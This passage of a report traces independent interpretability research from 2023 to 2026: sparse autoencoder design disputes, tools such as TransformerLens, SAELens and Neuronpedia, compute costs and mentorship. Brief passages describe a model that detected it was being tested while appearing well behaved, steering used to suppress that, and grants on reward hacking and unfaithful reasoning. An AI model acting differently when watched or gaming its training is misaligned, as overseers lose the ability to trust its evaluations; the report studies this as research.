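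Nanda sided with Anthropic on the main design difference, which was whether to use the same direction to detect a feature and to represent it. Cunningham and colleagues used one direction for both, but the best direction for each can differ when features overlap. Suppose two features have directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If only the second is active, a detector pointing along d₁ gives a false reading of 0.6. A detector e₁ = (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the first feature and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the second. The cosine similarity between e₁ and d₁ is 0.8. In Nanda's autoencoder, which could learn different directions for detecting and representing a feature, the median similarity was only 0.5.

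The smaller team was divided on this. In the comments on Huben's post, Ewart gave much the same argument for separate directions and said Cunningham thought a single direction was closer to how an MLP reads features. Huben saw an advantage in being able to subtract a feature so that its detector then reads zero, and doubted that existing measures of interpretability were good enough to settle the matter.

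Nanda raised a problem with Anthropic's choice to train its dictionary on MLP activations. An MLP layer compresses these activations before adding them to the residual stream. Nanda's model compresses 2,048 numbers to 512, and Anthropic's compresses 512 to 128, so in both models three-quarters of the dimensions can't affect the output. A dictionary trained on the activations wastes much of its capacity on those dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues mostly avoided this waste by working on the residual stream.

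Later researchers often started from Anthropic's version. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) extends the method to attention layers and, by its own account, closely follows the setup of Bricken and colleagues. The critic's prediction was accurate on this point, although the detailed training advice in the appendix to Anthropic's paper may have mattered as much as the strength of the paper's evidence.

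### What would have been lost without the independent paper

Anthropic's paper would almost certainly have appeared anyway. The company was already building the infrastructure for a large study in May 2023, before Cunningham and Smith published their replication of Conjecture's toy experiment in June. Sharkey estimated that Conjecture's report, which both teams drew on, saved four months at most. The later paper probably saved less time, since Anthropic's work was well under way by then.

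Outsiders would have lost more without the small team's work. From July 2023, the team's posts gave them evidence from a six-layer model that anyone could download, and the team's code was online by September. Anthropic had preliminary results on larger models that supported the same conclusion, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), its full study of Claude 3 Sonnet, did not appear until May 2024.

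By then Anthropic had moved from MLP activations to the residual stream, where the smaller team had worked. Huben pointed out the change in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* and thought that, apart from this and its far larger dictionaries, the autoencoder was almost identical to those both teams had used eight months earlier. The independent paper may have encouraged the move, and Cunningham was by then among Anthropic's authors. But the residual stream is an obvious place to look in a deep model, and Bricken and colleagues had already mentioned it as a possibility.

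The small team might well have arrived at the same improvements without Anthropic's paper, since it was already trying separate matrices and planning to restart dead entries. The size of the autoencoders would have been a harder problem. Bricken and colleagues calculated that, for an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary with 100 entries per neuron would need an autoencoder of about 20 billion parameters, nearly 50 times as many as Pythia-410M has in total. They expected much of the field's progress to depend on engineering at that scale, which they considered a strength of the leading AI companies.

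## Software and later studies, 2023 to 2026

Independent researchers wrote several of the tools that interpretability researchers now share. TransformerLens gives access to a language model's activations, SAELens trains sparse autoencoders, and Neuronpedia is a website for browsing the resulting features. Grants paid for much of this work before Decode Research, a small organisation, took over SAELens and Neuronpedia. The effect of the researchers' own studies is less clear, although a team of trainees described a fault in sparse autoencoders that newer designs try to reduce.

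### TransformerLens

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to try independent research. In the README, he recalls that open-source tools were excellent for running or training models but offered very little for studying their internals. He drew heavily on Garcon, a tool Anthropic had built for its own researchers. Open Philanthropy funded his independent research, but neither its grant entry nor the README connects that money to the library.

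With TransformerLens, a researcher can load an open model, run it on a sentence and save the activations from any layer. The researcher can also attach a function that changes or deletes activations while the model runs. Patching experiments, such as the 2023 test with Bob and Vanessa, involve both saving and changing activations.

Joseph Bloom and Bryce Meyer each maintained the library for a time. Meyer's 2023 LTFF grant was for open-source interpretability software. By May 2024 the code had moved from Nanda's personal GitHub account to the TransformerLensOrg account, according to Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLens*. Meyer still depended on grants. According to Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, he applied for two months of bridge funding in 2025 at Nanda's suggestion, and Nanda paid for it, disclosing that several of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later stepped back, and Jonah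 Larson, a software engineer who had worked with him elsewhere, became the main maintainer in February 2026.

Keeping up with new models was the hardest part of maintaining TransformerLens. In older versions, someone had to rewrite each model design inside the library, which took time and could introduce bugs. In April 2026, Larson (2026) announced version 3.0 in *TransformerLens 3.0*. This version leaves a model's original code in place and attaches to it through an adapter. One adapter works for every model with the same design, so the library's coverage grew from about two dozen model families to 48 architectures and 9,000 models.

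Version 3.0 can also complicate replication because it no longer adjusts a model's weights by default when loading the model. Researchers repeating an older study need to switch on a compatibility mode to get the same internal numbers.

### The GPT-2 autoencoders and SAELens

In February 2024 Bloom released 12 sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that interpretability researchers have studied extensively. Other researchers could download them and examine features without training their own. Bloom did the work at MATS with funding from Manifund and LightSpeed Grants. Nanda and Arthur Conmy mentored him.

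According to Bloom's post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, each dictionary has about 25,000 entries, or 32 for each dimension of the residual stream. Bloom trained each autoencoder on 300 million tokens, at least six times as many as Cunningham and colleagues typically used. The table gives results for five of the 12 autoencoders. The unmodified GPT2-Small has a loss of about 3.3.

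| Layer | Features active per token | Dictionary entries in use | Loss with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 80% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 26 | 86% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 50 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 71 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |

Even in the worst layer, perplexity rises only from about 27 to 36. Cunningham and colleagues reported a larger increase, but they used a different model and different text.

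It would be easy to conclude from the second column that later layers use more features, but the training method may have caused much of the increase. Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom that activations grow larger from layer to layer while the sparsity penalty setting, α, stayed the same. If activations and coefficients are *s* times larger, the squared error grows by s² and the penalty by only *s*:

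s²‖x − x̂‖² + αs Σ|cⱼ| = s²(‖x − x̂‖² + (α/s) Σ|cⱼ|)

The autoencoder therefore trains as if the penalty were α/s. In later layers, this penalty does less to keep the number of active features low.

Readers also found a bug in Bloom's code for ghost gradients, which he had credited with part of the improvement. Ghost gradients are an extra training signal that pushes unused dictionary entries towards whatever the autoencoder is failing to reconstruct. An unused entry has a negative value before the ReLU. Bloom's code applied the ReLU before calculating the extra signal, which turned that value into zero, so the signal did not train the encoder. Bloom added a correction to the post and ran further tests. He found that the autoencoders were still quite good, and that the later layers had few dead entries simply because he had made the dictionaries smaller.

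Bloom had previously needed 20 hours to train 50,000 features on a billion tokens, and now needed three hours to train 25,000 features on 300 million. If training time is proportional to the number of features and the number of tokens, the smaller job should take 20 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3 hours even without a faster method.

Bloom's training code became SAELens, which researchers use to train their own autoencoders or to load and analyse ones that others have released. TransformerLens dropped its own autoencoder support in favour of SAELens. The code started in Bloom's personal GitHub account and now belongs to Decode Research, which Bloom co-founded. *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) has four authors, including Curt Tigges and David Chanin. When Tigges left Decode, Nanda asked Chanin to apply for a grant to work on its projects, according to Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other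 Decode Research Projects*. Chanin now leads development of the library.

### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 small. He soon turned it into a game in which players explained what each neuron responded to. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) reports that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin decided the game served only a small part of one research question. In early 2024, with Bloom's guidance, he closed it and rebuilt the site for researchers who use sparse autoencoders.

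The site has a page for each feature, showing the text that activates it most strongly. These examples can mislead, so visitors can enter their own text to see whether it activates the feature. Smith had to write code for this kind of check in 2023. Visitors can also steer a model by turning a feature up or down.

All of Lin's earlier funding had run out by 9 February 2024, and he was paying for Neuronpedia himself, according to Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. He was also working more than 70 hours a week. The LTFF later funded him. By January 2025, Decode Research was operating the site, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025).

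The first autoencoders on the rebuilt site were Bloom's, which had about 295,000 features in total. Decode planned to produce 40 million feature pages for Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders from Google DeepMind, according to Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*. By March 2025, the site covered 11 models and held over 60 million features and 50 million explanations. Language models must have written nearly all of these explanations, so the explanations probably have the same weaknesses as the automatic descriptions in the 2023 experiments.

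### What the usage figures can show

TransformerLens had 19,350 downloads a week at the end of April 2026, according to DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026), and SAELens had 18,241, according to DepScope's *sae-lens* (2026). SAELens needs TransformerLens to run and normally installs it, so SAELens could account for as much as 94% of TransformerLens's downloads. Automated tests can also download a package many times without any researcher using it. Hugging Face hosts Bloom's GPT-2 autoencoders but does not count their downloads.

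Software that depends on a library is better evidence of its use. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, commenting on Meyer's 2025 application, wrote that more than 500 public GitHub repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Some of these repositories may contain course exercises instead of research, since Callum McDougall called the library invaluable to creating ARENA's course. The TransformerLens README lists eight papers and posts that used the library, and Nanda is an author of five.

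Researchers have also reused Bloom's code outside language models. The PyPI package *saev*, which trains autoencoders on image models, started from someone else's copy of that code. Reusing the code saved work, but these cases don't show how much. The people who replicated Anthropic's toy models in 2022 wrote their own code, and some users of these libraries could presumably have done the same.

### Bloom's research before the switch

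Bloom had received his Manifund grant to study decision transformers as simpler stand-ins for language models, in the hope of learning how networks represent goals. He reported on the first part of the grant on Manifund in early 2024.

Bloom and Jay Bailey spent three months on a model that had learned to move around a small simulated grid. Their first attempts to trace how it computed its moves failed. The processing was spread over many parts of the network, and features overlapped extensively even though the model seemed to have plenty of room for them. Bloom later thought that earlier research had given him the wrong intuitions about this. In October 2023 he and Bailey published a post, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, in which they identified and altered some of the model's internal representations of the grid.

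Bloom then worked with Matthew Watkins on how GPT-J, an open language model, represents spelling. Language models can often spell, even though they receive whole tokens such as "small" rather than individual letters. Bloom and Watkins found directions in GPT-J's token vectors that encode which letters a token contains. When they used these directions to remove a letter, the model tended to predict a later letter from the same word, an effect they could not have predicted. How often this happened depended on the letter's distance from the start of the word.

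Neither post attracted much attention on LessWrong. Bloom wrote that he could not claim to have "moved the needle" much on alignment or interpretability. He thought this was partly because the project had assumed language models would be harder to interpret than they proved. Other researchers told him the slow progress might be a reason to change direction. He asked his two main funders and Nanda whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, and they agreed.

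The switch led to the GPT-2 autoencoders and SAELens, neither of which was in the original plan. Manifund now calls the grant an early success and credits it with SAELens and Bloom's work with DeepMind on Gemma Scope. That account comes from a fundraising appeal, and Bloom also had money from LightSpeed and mentoring at MATS. Still, his funders deserve some credit for letting him drop a slow-moving project that an employer or a stricter funder might have expected him to finish.

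### Feature absorption and features that occur together

Bloom was soon mentoring others, including a team at LASR Labs that wrote *A is for Absorption* in 2024. The trainees included Hardik Bhatnagar, and Chanin was also an author. The paper, which was accepted at a workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, showed that the pressure towards sparsity can make an autoencoder divide information among its features in misleading ways, so that a feature that appears to have one clear meaning fails to activate in some cases where it should.

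A small example shows how this can happen. Let G be the direction for "starts with S" and H the direction for the word "short". Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. Most words that start with S have the activation G, but "short" has both features, so its activation is G + H. Compare two dictionaries:

| Dictionary entries | Coefficients for "short" | L1 penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|
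| G and H | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| G and (G + H)/√2 | 0 and √2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, and the penalty for other S words is 1 in both, so training favours the second for its lower penalty on "short". There, the entry for "starts with S" activates on every S word except "short", because the more specific entry has absorbed the "starts with S" direction. A researcher who looked only at the top examples would see a clean feature for the letter S and have no reason to suspect an exception.

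The encoder can produce this result by detecting the first entry along G − H, which gives 1 for ordinary S words and 0 for "short". The single direction that Cunningham and colleagues used would give 1 for both, so the separate directions that Nanda and Ewart favoured make this kind of absorption possible.

Absorption matters most to anyone who wants to use a feature as a detector, since the cases the feature misses may be hard to anticipate. Peng and colleagues later mention absorption and dead entries as problems that newer autoencoder designs try to reduce.

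A second project grew out of Bloom's GPT-2 release. His post had suggested that newcomers look for features that activate together, and Matthew Clarke took up the suggestion. Clarke had spent a decade in academic research, mainly modelling cancer cells. He worked on the project alone for three months, with a break for surgery, during a fellowship at PIBBSS, another AI safety programme. Late in 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom asked in *Compositionality and Ambiguity* for a month or two of living costs to finish it.

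The team wanted to know how many features make more sense as groups than individually. They recorded which features activated together in Bloom's GPT-2 autoencoders and drew these as networks. Autoencoders with smaller dictionaries had more of these groups. Some groups seemed to track a continuous quantity, such as how far a token was through a web address, and others uncertainty about which meaning of a word was intended. Describing each feature separately would not have shown this. These were early results, and the team had not yet tested whether changing a whole group affects the model more cleanly than changing one feature. Bloom compared autoencoders to a microscope and the project to checking whether something in the image was only a scratch on the lens.

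Other autoencoder projects have less of a public record. In the 2024 proposal *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders*, Thaman planned to extend the 2023 method of removing features in one layer and measuring the effect on the next. Thaman wanted to develop an algorithm that would find whole circuits, the chains of features behind a behaviour. A regrantor funded the work, but there are no results on the project page.

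### How researchers now regard sparse autoencoders

By 2026 researchers expected much less of sparse autoencoders than in 2023 but had not abandoned them. The case against them rests mainly on two large comparisons that Peng and colleagues review. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A simple classifier that used autoencoder features did no better than one that used the model's own activations, even when training data were scarce or partly mislabelled. Wu and colleagues found that four simpler methods were better than the autoencoder at detecting 500 concepts. Ordinary prompting was also better than the autoencoder at making a model write about a chosen concept.

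An autoencoder calculates its features from the activation, so they cannot contain any information that the activation lacks, and they usually lose some. This explains the result on detection, and absorption may make detection worse still. These tasks all start with a concept that the researcher has already chosen, whereas Peng and colleagues recommend autoencoders for finding concepts that were not chosen in advance. In one study they cite, researchers used an autoencoder's features to find what predicts whether people engage with a news headline.

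Nanda drew the same distinction from his team's experience at Google DeepMind in a late 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year they tried to improve the reconstructions, and Nanda says he did not learn much from this. They made faster progress once they tried to use the autoencoders for specific tasks.

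Grant-funded researchers also helped build better tests. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing autoencoders, and its 15 authors include Lin, Tigges, Bloom and Chanin. Chanin has since added a test to SAELens that uses about 16,000 artificial features, far more than Conjecture used in 2022.

Google DeepMind continued to release autoencoders after its team gave them lower priority. In January 2026 Neuronpedia added Gemma Scope 2, which has more than 64 million features from autoencoders and related networks for ten Gemma 3 models. The site now also includes newer methods. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced a collaboration with Anthropic on natural language autoencoders in May 2026. In November it announced ICA Lens, named after independent component analysis, the older technique that had come closest to sparse autoencoders in the 2023 comparison.

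### What newcomers worked on in 2025 and 2026

Nanda also argued in his talk that researchers should stop aiming for a near-complete understanding of a network and work on problems where they can measure whether they have helped. His main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had seemed perfectly behaved in safety tests but had often detected that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the activations for a prompt about being in a test and subtracted those for a prompt about talking to a real user. They used the difference to make the model stop treating the situation as a test, so that they could measure its behaviour properly.

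This technique is even simpler than training an autoencoder, but it needs a model capable enough to notice that it is being tested. Nanda had told newcomers in the TransformerLens README that a small model in an online notebook was enough for many important problems. In the talk, he said that work like Anthropic's had become possible only very recently, with much more capable models. Newcomers who follow the new advice will often need larger models than Pythia-70M or GPT-2 small. They also have less time to explore, because Nanda's team aims to check after two weeks whether an idea has led to a measurable result.

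Nanda supervises newcomers at MATS and gives grants to others, so his views probably influence what they choose. His donations on Manifund fit this. In 2024 he funded projects to train, improve and understand sparse autoencoders. The later research grants mostly concern how models behave:

- unfaithful reasoning, in which the reasoning a model writes out does not reflect how it reached its answer
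- reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers intended
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output although the output seems unrelated to it.

But he made the first grants for research on unfaithful reasoning about a year before the talk, so the change it described was already under way. One regrantor's choices are also weak evidence about newcomers in general.

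Manifund lists the titles and amounts of these grants but not their results. The results of the software grants are easier to trace. Meyer's bridge funding contributed to TransformerLens 3.0, and Chanin has added several new types of autoencoder to SAELens. In spring 2026, Neuronpedia featured two smaller tools, Zach Goldfine's program for replicating interpretability papers and Davide Zani's package for studying any model on Hugging Face with one line of code. Neuronpedia did not mention who, if anyone, had paid for them.

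AI agents can now do part of this work. In March 2025, Lin reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had built a new steering app from Neuronpedia's components after a single prompt, with no corrections. Larson is developing a tool that uses Claude to write the first versions of TransformerLens adapters, which volunteers have been writing by hand. Nous Research's *SAELens* is a set of instructions for the company's Hermes agent on how to train and analyse autoencoders.

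Agents very probably run some of the small experiments that independent researchers used to do themselves, since an experiment like Smith's in 2023 now takes a few commands and a downloaded model. But none of these examples includes a count of such experiments, or a finding that an agent made without a researcher choosing the question.

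## Researchers' reports on compute and mentorship

Independent researchers reported that they could usually afford to study small language models, but that larger ones were hard to pay for with a personal grant. Many also had to find their own supervision. These accounts come from progress reports, funding proposals, acknowledgements and personal essays, and some of the writers had reason to care what impression they made. Joseph Bloom and Lawrence Chan, for example, wrote for people who might fund them again.

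Researchers' accounts are most reliable on costs, dates and publications, because outsiders can check these. Admissions of weakness also deserve some trust, since they could have discouraged a funder. A mentor's contribution is much harder to judge, because nobody knows how the same researcher would have done alone. Researchers who struggled and left have also probably written less about their experience than those who stayed.

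### The cost of training an autoencoder

In an early 2024 progress report on Manifund, Bloom estimated that training one sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small would take 12 hours on a machine that cost $3 an hour. That is $36 per autoencoder, or $432 for the 12 he had in mind. He called this a lower bound because it left out larger models, later analysis of features and experiments with training settings.

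Trying five sparsity penalties and three learning rates on each of 12 layers would take 180 runs and cost $6,480. Bloom had an annual computing budget of $10,000 and thought it might be two to five times too small, which implies a need for $20,000 to $50,000 a year. The higher amount is more than half of what the median LTFF stipend would pay over a year.

This was a forecast, and the autoencoders Bloom released in February 2024 probably cost less. By then he was training smaller dictionaries on less text, and each took about three hours. At the same hourly price, the final 12 would have cost $108, not counting failed and discarded runs.

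Bloom mostly had enough money and did not ask for more. He mildly preferred access to a computing cluster, or credit he could spend only on computing, to cash because he did not want the stress of holding a large sum. He was still unsure whether training many autoencoders would speed up his research much.

Cunningham and colleagues' hour-long runs were far cheaper. They used an A40 card, which rented for $0.59 an hour in November 2026, according to Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing*. At that price, Bloom's $36 would pay for about 60 runs. The team did not pay for its computing because CoreWeave donated it, and OpenAI donated model credits.

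The credits may have mattered more than the hardware. Scoring each feature required predictions for 640 tokens, so comparing five methods at a single layer, which involved 750 features, required predictions for 480,000 tokens. The acknowledgements don't give a dollar value for either gift, so we can't tell which was worth more.

Limited access also affected the quality of the scores. OpenAI's researchers had used GPT-4 for both the descriptions and the predictions. The scoring method requires probabilities that OpenAI's public service returned only for GPT-3.5, so the team had to use that weaker model for the predictions. The team also acknowledged that random text would be the better test if the sample were large enough. But a random sample of only 640 tokens per feature would usually miss the strongest activations, so they settled for the mixed score. A larger sample would have used more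 credits.

### Why larger models cost so much more

If an activation has n dimensions and the dictionary has R entries per dimension, the autoencoder's encoder and decoder matrices contain Rn² numbers each. Training on T activations from each of L layers therefore takes time roughly proportional to

L × R × n² × T

Bloom's dictionaries had 32 entries for each of 768 dimensions, while Cunningham and colleagues mostly used two for each of Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions. Bloom's autoencoders therefore needed 36 times as much arithmetic per activation:

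(32 × 768²) / (2 × 512²) = 36

Model width matters most because the arithmetic grows with its square. A model four times as wide as GPT-2 small and three times as deep would need 48 times as much arithmetic for the same R and T, raising Bloom's $432 to about $20,700, twice his annual budget. The researcher would also have to run the larger model to produce the activations, and might need more text or a bigger dictionary to get good features.

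Storage is also a problem. At four bytes per number, one layer's activations for Bloom's 300 million training tokens would fill about 920 gigabytes. Keeping all 12 layers on Runpod's network drives would cost more than $500 a month at 2026 prices, more than Bloom's estimate for the training itself. Bloom, like Nanda, instead kept a refillable pool of activations. It held about 500,000 of them, or 1.5 gigabytes, according to *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the download page for his autoencoders. With this method, a researcher who wants to try new settings later has to run the language model again.

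One person could still train an autoencoder on a single layer of a mid-sized model. But following features through every layer requires an autoencoder for each one, and estimating how many features a model has requires training a series of increasingly large dictionaries. Most individuals could not afford to do either for a large model, so they could not easily check whether their findings in GPT-2 small held in more capable models.

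Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) also wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of training a comprehensive set of autoencoders limited research outside industry. They worked at Google DeepMind and were announcing a free set of their own, so they had some reason to stress the problem, but the arithmetic supports their claim.

### Prices and free models in 2026

Computing has not become cheaper since then. In late 2024, Clarke and colleagues budgeted $1.19 an hour for an A100, a more powerful card than the A40. Two years later, that was still the lowest A100 price at Runpod, whose standard rate started at $2.09. Bloom did not name the card for his 12-hour run, but on an A100 it would cost about $14 at the lowest price and $25 at the standard one.

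Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) tracked advertised prices across 75 providers. The median hourly price for A100-generation cards rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For the newest cards it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, while for the oldest it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The listings varied from month to month, so part of each change may reflect a different mix of cards and sellers.

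Demand for GPU rentals grew so much that customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Most market observers had expected rental prices to fall steeply. Advertised prices overstate what many customers pay. For the H100, a faster card than the A100, the median advertised price in mid-October was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

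Free autoencoders have helped independent researchers more than the rental market has. Lieberum and colleagues released autoencoders for every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and for some layers of the 27-billion version. Researchers who download them only have to run the model. At two bytes per parameter, the 9-billion model takes up 18 gigabytes, so it fits on a card that Runpod rents for $0.50 an hour. The 27-billion model takes up 54 gigabytes and needs a card that costs about $2 an hour.

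Clarke and colleagues, who studied autoencoders that Bloom had already trained, expected to spend about $50 per person per week on computing, enough for 42 hours on an A100 at the price they quoted. Their one-month budget was $6,400, with $400 for computing and $6,000 for pay.

Anyone can download large open-weight models, but running them is expensive. A model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes and needs at least six 80-gigabyte cards. Six H100s at Runpod's lower standard rate cost about $17 an hour, so Bloom's $10,000 would pay for 24 days of continuous use. This cost affects researchers who want to study behaviour that small models may not show, such as recognising a safety test.

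### Computing budgets in fellowships

Fellowships now come with far more computing than Bloom or Clarke had planned for. Anthropic provides each of its fellows with about $15,000 of computing a month for four months. MATS raised its computing budget from $12,000 for the 12 weeks of its summer 2026 round to $8,000 a month in the autumn. For winter 2027, it offers up to $16,000 a month for technical projects and up to $8,000 for others.

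| Source of computing | Amount per person per month |
|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues' proposal, 2024 | About $200 |
| Bloom's original budget | About $830 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | About $4,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $8,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical projects | Up to $16,000 |
| Anthropic fellowship, 2026 | About $15,000 |

At Runpod's lower standard rate, $15,000 would run seven H100s continuously for a month. This report does not count Anthropic's fellows as independent researchers because a laboratory pays them, but interpretability is one of the fellowship's research areas, and fellows compete with independent researchers on many of the same questions.

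OpenAI (2026) announced a similar fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. It includes a stipend, computing support and credits for OpenAI's models, but the announcement gives no amounts and does not list interpretability among the fellowship's priorities. Fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic also tells fellows, in the terms for its 2026 rounds, to expect to work mainly with open models and public services. Fellows at both companies can therefore run bigger experiments than most grantees, but largely on models that grantees can also use.

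### What supervisors contribute

A good supervisor helps a newcomer choose a problem, criticises the work and says when to drop it. MATS fellows settle the scope of a project with their mentor in the first few weeks. They then check in regularly with the mentor and a research manager, refine their questions, and complete a research plan and a poster. One group of MATS mentors, from Anthropic, pitches projects to its fellows, who can also propose their own ideas, and meets them weekly.

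Neel Nanda supervised Bloom's work at MATS on two questions about sparse autoencoders. The first was whether they capture all the information researchers want. Bloom compared testing this to reading an organism's DNA, printing a copy and putting it back. The organism should survive if the copy is complete, but the language model did worse when it ran on reconstructed activations. The second question was whether the pressure towards sparsity makes autoencoders misrepresent some information, and the work on feature absorption later showed that it can.

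Bloom does not separate Nanda's ideas from his own in his report, so it is weak evidence about what the supervision added. By his account, the supervision did clearly affect the form of the work, because Nanda expected the people he mentored to publish academic papers, whereas Bloom's two previous projects had ended as forum posts.

Bloom's mentors, Nanda and Arthur Conmy, seem not to have noticed a bug in his ghost-gradient code. A reader of *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* pointed it out within a day.

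Funders worry more about people who have no supervisor. Chan, who had assessed AI safety grants, raised this concern about himself in a 2023 proposal on Manifund. He had left a job at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to look for neglected research topics. He wrote that the main risk was that most independent researchers "don't do super well in terms of productivity". Evan Hubinger, who had worked with Adam Jermyn on toy models, commented that he thought alignment research without mentorship did not have a very good record. He still supported funding the full amount because Chan had done good work before.

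Both men had seen many projects, and neither gained anything by being pessimistic, since Chan was asking for money and Hubinger was explaining why he wanted to give it. But they offered impressions without figures, and neither compared independent researchers with equally experienced employed researchers. Newcomers may be unproductive mainly because they are new, in which case a supervisor would help only to the extent that teaching made them learn faster.

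### Finding help without a supervisor

Chan planned several substitutes. He arranged for MATS's support staff to hold him accountable and paid for a place in a shared office. He intended to find collaborators among doctoral students and at the research organisations FAR AI and Redwood Research, and hoped that senior researchers, including his doctoral advisers, would take an interest once he had early results. FAR AI and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, later provided his compute.

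Few newcomers could have arranged all this. Chan had already published research, and he could consider returning to METR or his doctorate when the money ran out. His plan is therefore a better guide to what experienced researchers need than to what beginners can get.

Cunningham and colleagues also thanked 14 people for discussions or comments on drafts, in addition to a proofreader. Five of the 14 belonged to the OpenAI team that had published the scoring method, so the small group could discuss its experiments with people who knew the method's weaknesses. Conmy, whose algorithm they used in the patching test, advised them too. The acknowledgements are good evidence that these conversations took place, because the people named would have noticed a false claim, but they do not show what anyone changed as a result.

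Clarke worked alone for about three months before Bloom offered more regular help. Under the proposal for finishing the project, Bloom would meet Clarke and Hardik Bhatnagar for one to two hours a week, review their work and help write it up. Bloom had been at MATS himself less than a year earlier. He estimated the chance of serious technical problems at under 20%. Clarke and Bhatnagar would have found this hard to judge without someone who knew the tools well.

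Choosing a problem is harder to delegate to friends or commenters. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth tells newcomers to ask themselves what the field's most important problems are and how they would solve them. He also recommends drawing on knowledge that others in the field lack, because people who look for an untried direction usually pick an obvious one. Bloom and Clarke both came from computational biology, and Bloom thought of sparse autoencoders as doing for neural networks what DNA sequencing does for cells.

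Wentworth argues that alignment theory suits independent researchers because nobody has yet agreed on the right concepts, so a newcomer with no allegiance to an existing approach can contribute. His advice fits research on sparse autoencoders less well. By late 2023, researchers in that field had a shared method and well-equipped competitors, so a fresh perspective was probably less useful to a lone researcher, and having no colleagues to explain the practical details was probably a greater disadvantage.

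Chan also tried to decide in advance what would count as failure, which is often a supervisor's job. He would consider the project a failure unless he produced at least two literature reviews, a blog post and a toy problem with preliminary results. Despite this threshold, he changed topic within months, and his final update describes two research papers instead. That was probably a better outcome, but a supervisor would at least have discussed the change with him first.

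### Living on a stipend

Independent researchers often cannot plan more than a few months ahead. Clarke and colleagues asked for at most two months of funding. The team warned that Clarke and Bhatnagar were both applying for other positions and might leave early, but thought that leaving would probably be a good outcome. A funder who cares mainly about the people might agree, but one who wants the finished paper has reason to prefer a longer grant.

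Pay varies a lot. Clarke and colleagues asked for $3,000 a month each, less than half the LTFF's median of about $6,700. Their budget was a rough plan, and its two-month version lists $18,000 in pay, although two people at the stated rate would cost $12,000. Chan asked for $10,000 a month, which also had to cover taxes, fees and the shared office. MATS's winter 2027 stipend comes to $6,400 a month, plus free housing. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, or roughly $16,700 a month, and provides workspace in Berkeley or London.

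Some researchers started work before they had a grant. Chan funded himself at first and hoped that funders would reimburse him if the project went well. Wentworth quit his job in late 2018 and received his first grant about a year later, after trying several other things. He guessed that someone with the same background who knew what they wanted could get one in a few months. Working without a grant requires savings, so the early stage is easier for people who have held a well-paid job. By contrast, in early 2024 Bloom had another six months of funding from LightSpeed Grants and was not taking MATS's stipend or flight reimbursement.

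Self-employed researchers also have to organise their own time and find their own company. Wentworth considers the lack of a ready-made agenda a large advantage for his readers. He was writing to recruit them and had done well working independently, earning about $90,000 that year. Someone who had tried working this way and disliked it would probably give different advice.

The LTFF's managers were more cautious. In 2023 they gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford. According to Zhang and colleagues, the managers thought a master's student faced less risk and personal hardship than an independent researcher, because universities tend to provide more social support. They thought this was truer of master's degrees than of doctorates. The degree would also help Mukobi apply for a doctorate or a policy job if research did not work out. But they expected him to get less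 mentoring relevant to AI alignment than people on MATS extensions.

This was a judgement about one applicant, and some of the managers were unsure that paying for master's degrees was worthwhile at all. Mukobi already knew Stanford from his undergraduate degree, so the move was less risky than usual. But the LTFF funded many independent researchers and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their difficulties. Its comparison also distinguishes companionship from expert mentorship. A researcher may have company at a university where nobody knows the research topic, and one who has a weekly call with an expert mentor may still be alone for the rest of the week.

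### Speed, openness and choice of topic

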